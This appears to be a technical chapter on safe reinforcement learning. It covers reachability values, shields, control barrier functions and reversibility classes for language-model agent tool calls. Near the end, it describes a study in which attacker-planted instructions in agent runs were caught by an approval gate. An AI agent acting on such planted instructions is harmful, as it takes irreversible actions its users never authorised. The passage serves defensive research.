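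## Reachability in continuous systems

The fixed-point algorithm for finite models checks states one by one, so it doesn't apply directly to a car whose speed and position can take any value in a range. Reachability analysis replaces the list of safe states with a function that is negative exactly where failure is unavoidable.

### A braking car

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most b. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2b), so a state with speed v and distance d is safe only if

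d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m. At exactly 40 m, only full braking is admissible, and the car comes to rest just touching the obstacle, which counts as safe in this example. Farther away, the driver has more choice. Suppose a controller picks a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds:

| Distance at 20 m/s | Admissible choices for the next 0.1 s |
|---|---|
| 39 m | none |
| 40 m | brake at 5 m/s² |
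| 41 m | brake at about 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 42 m | hold speed or brake |
| 43 m | accelerate at up to about 2.4 m/s², hold speed or brake |

At 39 m the car is already in a dead end.

To treat other systems in the same way, the designer chooses a safety margin g(s), a number that is negative in failure states and zero or positive elsewhere. For the car, g is the distance d. The safety value is the best achievable worst margin over time:

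V(s) = max over control choices of [ min over future times t of g(s(t)) ]

The car is closest to the obstacle when it stops, so V = d − v²/(2b). At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, a car that brakes fully stops 10 m short, so V is 10. The safe set contains the states where V is not negative, and it is the continuous counterpart of the viability kernel.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

Few systems have a formula for V as simple as the car's. In general, V is the solution of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which describes how the value changes as the system moves. If f(s, a) is the rate of change of the state under action a, and ∇V is the list of V's slopes in each state variable, then ∇V · f is the rate at which V rises or falls. With no time limit, the equation is

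0 = min { g(s) − V(s), max over a of ∇V(s) · f(s, a) }

Both terms must be at least zero, and at least one must equal zero. The first term is never negative because V, the worst margin over time, can't exceed g, the present margin. The second is never negative because some action always keeps V from falling. Where V is below g, the worst margin occurs later, and even the best action can only keep V constant.

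For a car that brakes at rate u, the second term is the largest value of −v + vu/b. The car uses up v metres of distance per second, while its stopping distance shrinks by vu/b metres per second. Under full braking, u equals b and the two cancel. At 20 m/s, braking at half strength lowers V by 10 metres each second, and holding speed lowers it by 20.

The equation also gives the admissible actions. If V is positive, the controller can take any action for a short enough time. If V is zero, it must take an action for which ∇V · f is not negative. If the controller acts at fixed intervals, it instead checks that V is still at least zero at the end of the interval, as in the table, and that the margin doesn't become negative in between.

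Real systems also face wind, uneven roads and errors in the model. Reachability analysis usually treats these as the moves of an opponent who picks a disturbance w from a fixed range. For a period that ends at a fixed time, the equation becomes

0 = min { g(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over w of ∇V · f(s, a, w) }

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives the same equation with the signs reversed, so positive values mean failure. V can have kinks where its slopes don't exist, so mathematicians use a generalised solution called a viscosity solution.

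If the road can reduce the car's maximum braking from 5 to 4 m/s² at any moment, the safe distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 m to 50 m. A car at 45 m then counts as unsafe even if the road ahead is dry. Ganai and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case analysis can be too cautious, and describe probabilistic versions as ongoing research. The guarantee also holds only within the assumed braking range. On ice that allows only 2 m/s², the car would need 100 m.

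### The cost of a grid

The standard numerical method divides the state space into a grid and computes V at every point. With 100 points per dimension, the grid for the braking car has 10,000 points. A six-dimensional system needs 10¹² points, and storing V at four bytes per point takes 4 terabytes. An 18-dimensional system would need 10³⁶ points.

According to a survey by Ganai and colleagues, engineers have used the grid method in practice on systems with at most six dimensions. Methods that exploit a system's structure can handle more dimensions, and the survey lists one set of results with ten. It also lists learned safety values for systems with 18 to 112 dimensions, the largest of which include lidar readings in their state. Nobody can compute a grid solution for systems that large, so researchers have no exact answer to compare the learned values with.

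### Learning a minimum over time

Reinforcement learning can estimate V from sampled transitions, without a grid. In discrete time and without disturbances, the safety value satisfies

V(s) = min { g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Instead of adding a reward to the future value, this equation keeps the smaller of the present margin and the future value.

After the change, the update is no longer a contraction, a property that most convergence proofs need. A contraction brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. For example, the equation for a broken-down car that will stay 10 m from the obstacle forever is V = min{10, V}. The correct value is 10, but 3 and −50 also satisfy the equation, so a learner that starts with either estimate will never correct it.

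In a finite model, the planner can avoid this by starting with V = g and letting the estimates fall, which finds the same safe states as the fixed-point algorithm. A neural network starts from random parameters and makes errors throughout training, so it needs an equation that corrects estimates that are too low.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version:

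V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min { g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

This update is a contraction with factor γ. For the broken-down car at γ = 0.9, an estimate of 3 becomes 3.7, then 4.33, and approaches 10. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and if the episode ends now, only the present margin counts.

### What discounting distorts

A run that might end early might end before the crash, so the discounted value can be positive in a dead end. Suppose the rover's margin is 1 everywhere except in Crater, where it is −1. In a state on Slope n steps from Crater, the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. At γ = 0.9, this is correctly negative one step away (−0.8), but it is positive at seven or more steps.

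| γ | Steps to Crater at which a dead end first looks safe | Updates that guarantee halving an initial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 693 |

The last two columns match because both depend on when γⁿ falls below one half. Using the value to detect failures ten times further ahead makes learning about ten times slower.

The same error affects the braking car. With steps of 0.1 seconds and γ = 0.99, the discounted value at 20 m/s is positive when the obstacle is at least about 35 m away, although the car needs 40 m to stop. This assumes the model lets the margin become negative as the car passes the obstacle's edge. A car that brakes fully from 35 m still hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. At γ = 0.999 the threshold is about 39.5 m. The solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1, but at any fixed γ below 1 it can classify unsafe states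 as safe.

The error goes in the opposite direction when the agent must reach a target while avoiding failure. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that its discounted equation can only make the set of successful starting states too small. Discounting acts like a chance of ending early, which is bad for an agent that has not yet reached the target, so it makes the estimate more cautious.

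### An operator that preserves the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid this misclassification by discounting the margins themselves. They multiply the margin at time t by e^(−λt), where λ is a positive discount rate, and then take the worst result. Since the factor is always positive, it can't turn a failure into a success. In simplified form, the equation for avoiding failure is

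V(s) = min { g(s), γ max over a of V(s′) }

On the rover's slope, the value n steps from Crater is now −γⁿ, which is negative however long the slope is. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction whose only fixed point is the discounted value they started from, which also solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. The match is therefore exact for this discounted value, which agrees with the undiscounted safety value only in sign.

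The size of the value becomes less informative. If the agent can stay safe forever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so with no time limit every safe state has a value of exactly 0. At γ = 0.9, a dead end 50 steps from Crater has a value of about −0.005, so a network with an error of 0.01 can't reliably distinguish it from a safe state. The formula no longer misclassifies distant failures, but a learner must estimate very small numbers accurately to use that improvement.

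The proofs assume that the dynamics don't change over time, that small changes in the state have limited effects, that the margin is bounded, and that there is no disturbance. The method uses a known model to simulate a short path for each control in a finite list, so El-Hajj and colleagues describe it more precisely as approximate dynamic programming.

They tested it on two small systems. The first was a double integrator, a point with a position and a velocity that must reach a target by accelerating or braking. The learned values closely matched a grid solution. But this system can reach the target from anywhere if it has unlimited time, so there was no boundary between success and failure to check. The second was a Dubins car, which moves forward at a constant 1 m/s and can only steer. It had to avoid a circular region, and the learned boundary matched that of an undiscounted grid solution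 well. The tests support the theory, but they don't show that the method works on systems with too many dimensions for a grid, because these two have only two and three dimensions.

### Safety and performance in one value

A safety value doesn't tell the agent which safe action is best for its task. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two objectives by using the safety value as a cap on the task value. Without disturbances or chance, their equation is

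Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) min { r, g } + γ min { r + V(s′), Q_safe(s, a) }

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the highest combined value in the next state, and Q_safe is the discounted safety value of action a under the agent's current policy. The designer first multiplies all safety margins by a constant K. If K is large enough, the cap doesn't affect safe actions, whose value is then the ordinary r + γV(s′). An unsafe action has a negative cap, so its value is negative however large its reward. The full version includes random transitions and an opponent who sees the agent's action before choosing a disturbance.

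With K = 330, the rover's "survey" action is worth 20, as before, and "descend" is worth about −237. With K = 10, the rover still avoids the descent, but the cap also limits its safe rewards. "Stay" at Base is then worth 9.1 and "climb" is worth 8.3, so the rover stays at Base and never earns the higher reward on Ridge.

Rao and colleagues prove that K is large enough if it is at least

(2 − γ) R_max / ((1 − γ) δ)

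where R_max is the highest reward and δ is the lowest safety value, before scaling, that any relevant safe policy has within the viability kernel. For the rover, R_max is 30 and δ is 1, which gives 330. If δ is zero, the theorem gives no finite K that guarantees the best safe performance.

The proof covers finite models in which a table stores every value, and it has two other conditions. First, the safety value must be clearly negative for every action that could leave the kernel. At γ = 0.9, this holds for "descend" only if Crater is at most six steps from Ridge. If Crater is 34 steps away, "descend" has a value of 30 − 330 × 0.9³⁴, or about 20.8, and the rover chooses it over surveying. Ordinary penalties have the same delay problem. Second, the theorem assumes that learning settles near values that already separate the actions that stay in the kernel from those that may leave it. It doesn't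 prove that learning reaches such values from an arbitrary start.

For larger problems, Rao and colleagues replace the tables with neural networks and call the resulting algorithm JointSAC. They tested it on 11 simulated control tasks, mostly walking and running robots, while a trained adversary disturbed the robot. Each average covers five training runs with 300 test episodes each. One comparison was with a safety filter, which in the form described by *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) intervenes only when safety requires it. Another was with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier. The table gives the return, followed by the average safety cost:

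| Task | JointSAC | Safety filter | PPO with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,267 / 0.03 | 1,170 / 0.00 | 1,074 / 0.97 |
| Walker | 2,870 / 0.00 | 973 / 0.00 | 3,963 / 0.25 |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit (v0) | 1,783 / 0.00 | 986 / 0.01 | 2,214 / 152.87 |
| Walker with speed limit (v0) | 1,842 / 0.01 | 547 / 0.35 | 1,583 / 1.56 |

JointSAC's average cost never exceeded 0.03, and it rounded to zero on seven tasks. The filter also had zero cost on seven tasks, but its returns were lower than JointSAC's on ten of the 11. The strongest evidence for the combined value is therefore that it reduces performance less than the filter does. Rao and colleagues have to tune K by trial and error, because very large values can make training unstable.

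### Emergency steering on a slippery road

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied a learned safety value to a production car. On their slippery test surface, the car could brake at only about 2.9 m/s², so stopping from 15 m/s would take about 38 m. Steering may avoid an obstacle in less space, but it can also make the car skid. Their safety margin therefore combines the gap between car and obstacle with a measure of the car's stability.

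The state has six dimensions: forward and sideways speed, turning rate, and the obstacle's relative position (two numbers) and heading. Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres, which yielded about 4.4 million training examples after the researchers added mirrored and shifted copies. A network learned the value from these recordings using the discounted equation with γ = 0.99. When speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, the learned unsafe region grew mainly in front of the obstacle, as the braking formula would suggest.

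This value is defined with a worst-case disturbance, but the training target uses only the next state in each recording. Training therefore covered the disturbances that occurred during the tests, without an opponent searching for worse ones.

Jiang and colleagues then trained a steering policy in simulation. They didn't use the value to remove actions. A state outside the learned safe set instead incurred a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy had to keep its expected discounted cost below 1, which still allows it to leave the safe set in some runs. The researchers compared three versions over ten random seeds:

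| Safety cost | Multiplier update | No collision | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety value | PID controller | 100% | 100% |
| Present margin only | PID controller | 100% | 70% |
| Learned safety value | Standard | 100% | 90% |

A PID controller adjusts the Lagrange multiplier according to the current excess cost, its accumulated total and its trend. All three versions avoided the obstacle. The learned value helped the car return to its lane without leaving the road or turning too far. However, with ten seeds, the difference between 70 and 100 per cent may come from only three runs.

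In a comparison on the real car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off, the policy's peak sideways speed was 0.67 m/s, against 1.24 m/s for a conventional planner and controller. Its peak steering angle was 5.0 degrees instead of 11.3, and it kept larger margins for both distance and stability. The paper presents this as a single comparison case, so the result shows that the policy can work on a real car but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

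### Guarantees with a neural network

The convergence proofs do not extend to a value approximated by a neural network. Each training step computes a target from the equation and then adjusts the network to fit it. Computing the target may be a contraction, but the combined step need not be. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether training converges to the right solution, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their strict safety guarantee no longer holds with neural networks.

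A designer can recover a guarantee by proving a limit on the network's error. If the estimate is within ε of the true safety value in every state, any state with an estimate of at least ε is safe. But good results on sampled states don't prove such a limit, because the network may be wrong between the samples.

The designer could instead measure how closely the network satisfies its equation. For a contraction with factor γ, a mismatch of at most η in every state limits the error to η/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a mismatch of 0.1 m allows an error of up to 10 m, a quarter of the braking car's stopping distance at 20 m/s. With the equation of Fisac and colleagues, this bound covers only the network's error relative to the discounted value, which can itself classify a gap as safe when it is 5 m too short.

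For a system as simple as the car, the controller can check a proposed action without the network. It simulates the action for 0.1 seconds, followed by full braking. If the simulated car stops in time and the model is accurate, the action is safe even if the network's estimate is wrong.

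## Enforcing action restrictions while the agent acts

An admissible set protects an agent only if some component applies it at every step. A lookup table can do this in a four-state model, but larger systems have too many states for a table, and their designers usually write safety requirements as rules about events, such as "a valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens". A shield is a component outside the learner that enforces such rules by removing or replacing unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea to reinforcement learning from earlier work on software that reacts to its surroundings. The paper's shields operate from the start of training and stay in place after it ends.

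### From written rules to allowed actions

A program computes the shield from two inputs. The first is a specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("always") and X ("at the next step") to ordinary logic. The specification may contain only safety rules, meaning rules whose violations always show up after finitely many steps. "The tank never runs dry" is a safety rule, but "the tank is full at some point" isn't, because a tank that has never been full may still fill up later.

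The second input is an abstraction, a coarse finite model of the environment. It must include everything that can happen, but it needs no probabilities or rewards.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. After every switch, the valve must keep its setting for three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The learner must save energy without being told how energy use depends on the water level.

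The program turns the rules and the abstraction into a game. On each turn, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever breaks a rule. For the tank, the game has 602 states. Solving it gives the winning region W, which contains the states from which the system can avoid losing whatever the environment does. This is the viability kernel of the game, with the environment as an opponent. The allowed actions are then

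A(g, l) = { a : next(g, l, a) is in W }

where g is the state of the shield and l is the latest observation.

The tank's shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nobody draws water. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100, which breaks the rule. The shield also keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it could lower the level by 3 litres. The shield has to track when the valve last switched, so the allowed actions can differ between two moments with the same water level.

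Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shielded agent never breaks the rules if the environment behaves as the abstraction describes. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if the action would be dangerous in some environment that fits the abstraction. That action may still be safe in the real environment, so a coarser abstraction leads to more unnecessary blocking.

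A shield built this way stops blocking actions once an observation falls outside the abstraction. The shield only has to work in environments that fit its model, so any such observation counts as a win for the system in the game. If a faulty valve lets in 5 litres in one second, for example, the shield enters a state in which every action is winning. A designer who uses this construction should add a separate fallback for that case.

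### Filtering before or after the choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before the agent chooses one. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with smaller action sets, so learning works as it does with a mask. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. This kind of shield also works with an already trained policy that can't take a list as input, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

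With a post-posed shield, the designer must decide what the agent learns from an action it chose but didn't carry out. Suppose the rover on Ridge chooses "descend" and the shield makes it survey instead, so it earns 2 and stays on Ridge. If the agent credits that reward to "descend", the Q-value of "descend" becomes 20, the same as for "survey". The agent then has no reason to stop choosing "descend", which is harmless only while the shield is running. If the agent instead records a punishment of −1, the Q-value becomes −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and the agent learns to prefer surveying without ever descending. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that punishment doesn't guarantee a final policy free of unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay on in both cases.

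The agent can also submit several ranked actions. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent can update its estimates for all the rejected actions in a single step.

Standard convergence proofs still apply if the learner can observe the shield's state, such as the time since the valve last switched, and if the shield's rule for choosing replacement actions stays fixed during training. The agent, shield and environment then form an ordinary MDP.

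Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on five problems:

| Task | What the shield prevents | Time to compute | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9×9 grid | hitting walls, staying on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | faster |
| Robot on a 15×9 grid | hitting walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s | faster |
| Car driving round a block | hitting walls | 2 s | faster |
| *Seaquest*, a submarine video game | running out of oxygen, surfacing needlessly | not given | none |
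| Water tank | overflow, running dry, switching too soon | under 1 s | same policy, sooner |

The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. On the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties didn't reach the highest reward. Punishing corrected actions also hurt performance on the larger grid, where only the agent that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route.

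These tasks suited the method because both grids had exact abstractions and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator, while the agent received only the screen image. A shield for a real submarine would need sensors to measure both oxygen and depth.

### Shields for random environments

Where some risk is unavoidable, a shield of this kind may block every action. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, instead compare each action's risk with that of the safest action. They define the risk of an action as the lowest probability of failure within the next h turns if the agent takes it, and allow an action if

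δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest risk of any available action

At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one, and at δ = 1 it allows only the safest. The safest action always passes this test, whereas a fixed risk limit, such as 1 per cent, can rule out every action. But when the safest action has a 30 per cent risk, the shield at δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a 60 per cent risk.

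Calculating these risks in advance for every state takes a lot of computation. In an earlier study with a similar setting, an offline shield with a ten-step horizon took about six hours to compute. Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate the risks between decisions. While a robot travels along a corridor, the program calculates the risk of each corridor the robot could take next, considering only the situations the robot might encounter on arrival.

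They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the opponent chose its routes at random with known probabilities. Looking up to 17 turns ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 turns ahead took up to about three seconds, and the time grows exponentially beyond that. With a horizon of 15 turns, the shielded agent won about 96 per cent of its games after training, against 54 per cent for an unshielded one. Like any analysis with a finite horizon, this shield can miss dead ends that lead to a crash beyond the horizon.

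Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both cap the total probability of failure and allow every safe policy. Suppose a coin toss sends the rover to a north or a south ridge, descending from either ridge always crashes it into a crater, and the designer allows a failure probability of 0.5. A policy that descends from only one of the ridges meets the limit, so a shield that allows every safe policy must allow "descend" on both. But it then also allows a policy that descends from either ridge and always crashes. The shield can't block only that policy, because what the rover does on one ridge doesn't reveal what it would have done on the other.

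A shield that guarantees the limit therefore has to make an assumption about the branches the agent didn't take. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and permits extra risk only after the agent has acted more safely than assumed. In Heck and colleagues' experiments, it allowed the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield assumes the best, so its safety guarantee is weaker. It blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. A third construction starts from recorded histories and adds permissions while keeping the total risk within the limit. It was much more permissive than the pessimistic shield and just as safe, though it may need a large number of histories.

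Several other papers from 2026 measure what shields achieve in practice:

- *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in a gridworld where they could slip into lava. With risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, there were few violations and rewards rose early. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.
- *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from experience. Estimating the model and updating the shield were the most expensive steps, and a randomly moving opponent required more data than fixed obstacles.
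- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) uses a separate critic to estimate the safety of options, which are multi-step actions. All the methods it compared took about the same time to train.

### Listing bad actions by hand

Some designers have no model to compute a shield from. In *Safety Through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) ask the user to list the states in which particular actions are unsafe or certain to be suboptimal. When the agent picks an action listed for its current state, the shield replaces it with one from a simple backup rule. For a simulated car, the list bars steering further towards the edge once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the lane to the edge, and the backup rule reverses the steering. The list doesn't have to be complete, because the agent is supposed to generalise from it.

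The method assumes that transitions are deterministic and that an unsafe action immediately ends the run with the lowest possible reward, so every unsafe action is also suboptimal. The rover's "descend" action violates the second assumption because it gives a reward of 30 and the crash happens one step later.

In tests, agents with such lists learned to balance a pole on a cart in 200 episodes, while an ordinary agent hadn't finished learning after 500. The car learned to stay on the road in 40 episodes. The gain was smaller in the video game *Flappy Bird*, where agents with lists took 1,550 episodes and an ordinary agent took 1,750. A shield like those Alshiekh and colleagues compute did worse in all three tasks, but the comparison wasn't quite fair, because the shield's rules in the balancing task covered only the pole's angle, although a run also ended when the cart moved too far to one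 side.

These tests also give some evidence about how post-posed shields affect learning. The precomputed shield corrected the agent's actions but credited the outcomes to the actions the agent had originally picked. With this shield, the agent in the car let momentum carry it very close to the edge of the road. Politowicz and colleagues suspect that it relied on the shield for control instead of learning the consequences of its actions.

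They concede that their shield can't stop a failure that earlier actions have already made inevitable. They also say that shields in general guarantee safety for only a single step, which is true of a hand-written list and of any rule that checks only the next state. A shield computed from a safety game, however, covers all later steps if the abstraction is right.

### Control barrier functions

When actions are continuous, a filter can adjust an unsafe command slightly instead of replacing it with a different action. Control engineers often do this with a control barrier function, a smooth function that is zero or positive in safe states. *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections* (2026) cites an early application to adaptive cruise control from 2014.

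Suppose the state x changes at the rate f(x) + B(x)u under control u. As *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out, h qualifies if every state has an available control that satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The margin can shrink, but only more slowly as it gets smaller, and at zero it cannot shrink at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

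The filter takes the command u_nom from the ordinary controller and finds the smallest correction that meets the condition:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over available controls u, subject to the condition above

The condition is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so a computer can usually solve this many times a second.

For the braking car of the previous section, h can be the safety value d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest possible braking. If u is the braking rate, the condition becomes

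u ≥ b(1 − αh/v)

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the filter requires the following:

| Distance | Margin h | Least braking allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 |
| 50 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 5 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | 5 m/s² |

If the driver wants to hold speed at 50 m, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing. At 39 m the condition requires 5.25 m/s², more than the brakes can supply, so the optimisation has no solution and the designer needs a fallback such as full braking. Doubling α delays the first intervention at this speed from 60 m to 50 m.

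Finding a suitable h is the hard part. The distance d alone would not work. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the rate of change of d is −v whatever the driver does at that moment, and the condition would not limit u.

A filter that keeps a system safe can still stop it from completing its task. Suppose a robot heads straight for a goal directly behind a round obstacle. Near the obstacle, the filter cancels the forward part of the command, and because the command has no sideways part, the robot stops. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create several of these unwanted resting points even when the original controller always reaches its target. Some are stable, so a robot pushed slightly away from one returns to it. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered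 systems that circle forever or drift away without limit.

Errors in f or B cause a different problem, since the filter uses them to predict what a correction will do. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a mismatch between simulator and reality can make the filter push the command in the wrong direction. The paper's remedy is to learn a safety value for each state-action pair, so the filter doesn't need to predict the next state.

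*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't lower the agent's final performance compared with training directly under the same hard constraint. The constraint itself can still lower performance, as it does for the rover. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), shielded agents in physical conditions outside their training range had lower rates of safety violations than standard constrained methods, with competitive returns and little extra computation.

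### Tool calls and what it takes to undo them

Language model agents act by calling tools, such as programs that edit files, query databases or send emails. The list of tools is usually the same at every step, but the effect of a call depends on its arguments and on the state of the system. The same database tool can correct one entry or empty a whole table. Deleting a file does little harm if a backup exists but may otherwise be permanent.

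Nobody has a transition model that covers a company's files, databases and correspondents, so a designer can't compute a shield by solving a game. A simpler approach is to classify each call by what it would take to undo it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. The agent can delete a file that it has just created.
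- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. The agent can send a correction to an email, or cancel a booking for a fee.
- **Irreversible** actions can't be put right at any reasonable cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The word "idempotent" is slightly misleading here. In mathematics, an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so deleting a file is idempotent. Zhai and colleagues also require the action to leave the world unchanged.

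When a user changes the instructions halfway through a task, the cost to the agent depends on the kind of action it has already taken. An idempotent action costs nothing to abandon, and a reversible one costs only as much as its inverse, which is usually little. A compensable action that conflicts with the new instructions always has some cost, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy them fully. These results follow directly from the definitions. A better planner can't unsend an email, so the only way to reduce these costs is to change the tools or postpone the irreversible steps.

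Zhai and colleagues also propose measuring a task by the share of its tools, ρ, that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard to undo. But ρ doesn't account for how often the agent calls each tool. An agent with three reading tools and one email tool has ρ = 0.75, but it may send only one email in 12 steps, below the claimed minimum average of three.

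Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, undoes what it can from that point on, and plans again. They tested it on tasks such as organising an event, using simulated tools and the language model DeepSeek-V3. A second model scored the results from 1 to 5. The algorithm averaged 3.07, close to the 3.17 of an agent that undid everything and started again. It discarded 0.8 completed steps per run instead of 11.4, but used about 137,000 tokens per run instead of 117,000.

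### A five-level scheme for real tools

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) apply a similar scheme to real software. They labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | no effect | 333 | act |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 | act, then notify |
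| R2 | the agent can compensate at a known, limited cost | 18 | ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 | ask each time |
| R4 | irreversible | 115 | never act without authorisation |

A tool's label reflects the worst thing the tool can do, and rules can lower the class for particular arguments. A rule must do so only when the arguments match a form known to be harmless. Checking that a database query begins with "SELECT" is not enough, because such a query normally only reads data but can call a function that changes something. An unknown tool counts as R4 unless a trusted label covers it.

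MCP lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi could translate these marks into their own classes for 481 tools. The two labels differed for 118 of those tools, with the marks giving the higher class in 85 cases and the lower in 33. No mark translates to R2 because the marks can't express compensation.

These disagreements don't show which label is right. *Can You Undo It?* is a preprint by the scheme's developers and has not been independently reviewed. The only human reviewer was one of the two authors, who mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed. Even so, only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were higher.

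Their recovery experiments are more informative, because they compare the state of a system before and after an attempt to undo something. Exact restoration needs a complete record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The tests, all on artificial data, found several ways for this to fail:

- An agent edited a file and another person then edited it too. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work every time. Merging the versions kept that work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and otherwise left the decision to a person.
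- An agent created a database table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state and destroyed the new row, so a check that compared only the first and last states would have reported success.
- An agent closed a browser tab that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab recovered text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three lost text from a rich-text editor.

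The same tool call can therefore belong to different classes, depending on what the system has saved and who has used it since.

### Blocking, asking and making actions undoable

Blocking every R4 action is the simplest policy and needs no human attention. But Waghmare and Sufi count any message to an outsider as R4, since deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it. An agent under this policy couldn't answer a customer's email, much like the rover that stays at Base because surveying carries a one-in-a-million risk.

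Asking a person first keeps such actions available but causes frequent interruptions. To estimate how frequent, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of a Claude model and counted the calls at which their gate, which requests approval for R2 and above, would have done so. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run. The agent originally succeeded in 770 of these runs, and only 119 of those would have finished without a request. No people took part in the replay, so it doesn't show how carefully anyone would have read the requests.

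The other runs contained instructions planted by an attacker. In 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could link the attacker's success to a particular call. Their gate would have required confirmation for all 29 calls. A simple rule that requires confirmation before every write would have caught 18, with almost as many confirmation requests in the harmless runs as the gate. The gate would have caught the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read private data.

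Making an action reversible changes its consequences, as the winch did for the rover. If the system saves a private file before the agent edits it, the edit can move to R1 and the agent can proceed without asking. The system must confirm the copy before the call, and if saving fails, the edit returns to its original class. In the replay, 15 of 59 additions to files qualified, and 14 of them were in runs with planted instructions. None of the 15 was among the 29 linked attack calls. But if the agent doesn't ask first, nobody has a chance to stop the edit, so the saved copy helps only if someone notices the mistake while the copy still exists.

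Restoring a saved copy can't undo a disclosure or a settled payment, so calls that cause either one still need approval or a block. A designer can sometimes split such a call into a reversible step and a final one. For example, an email tool could let the agent save and edit drafts freely, and require approval only before sending.

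## Exploring without irreversible mistakes

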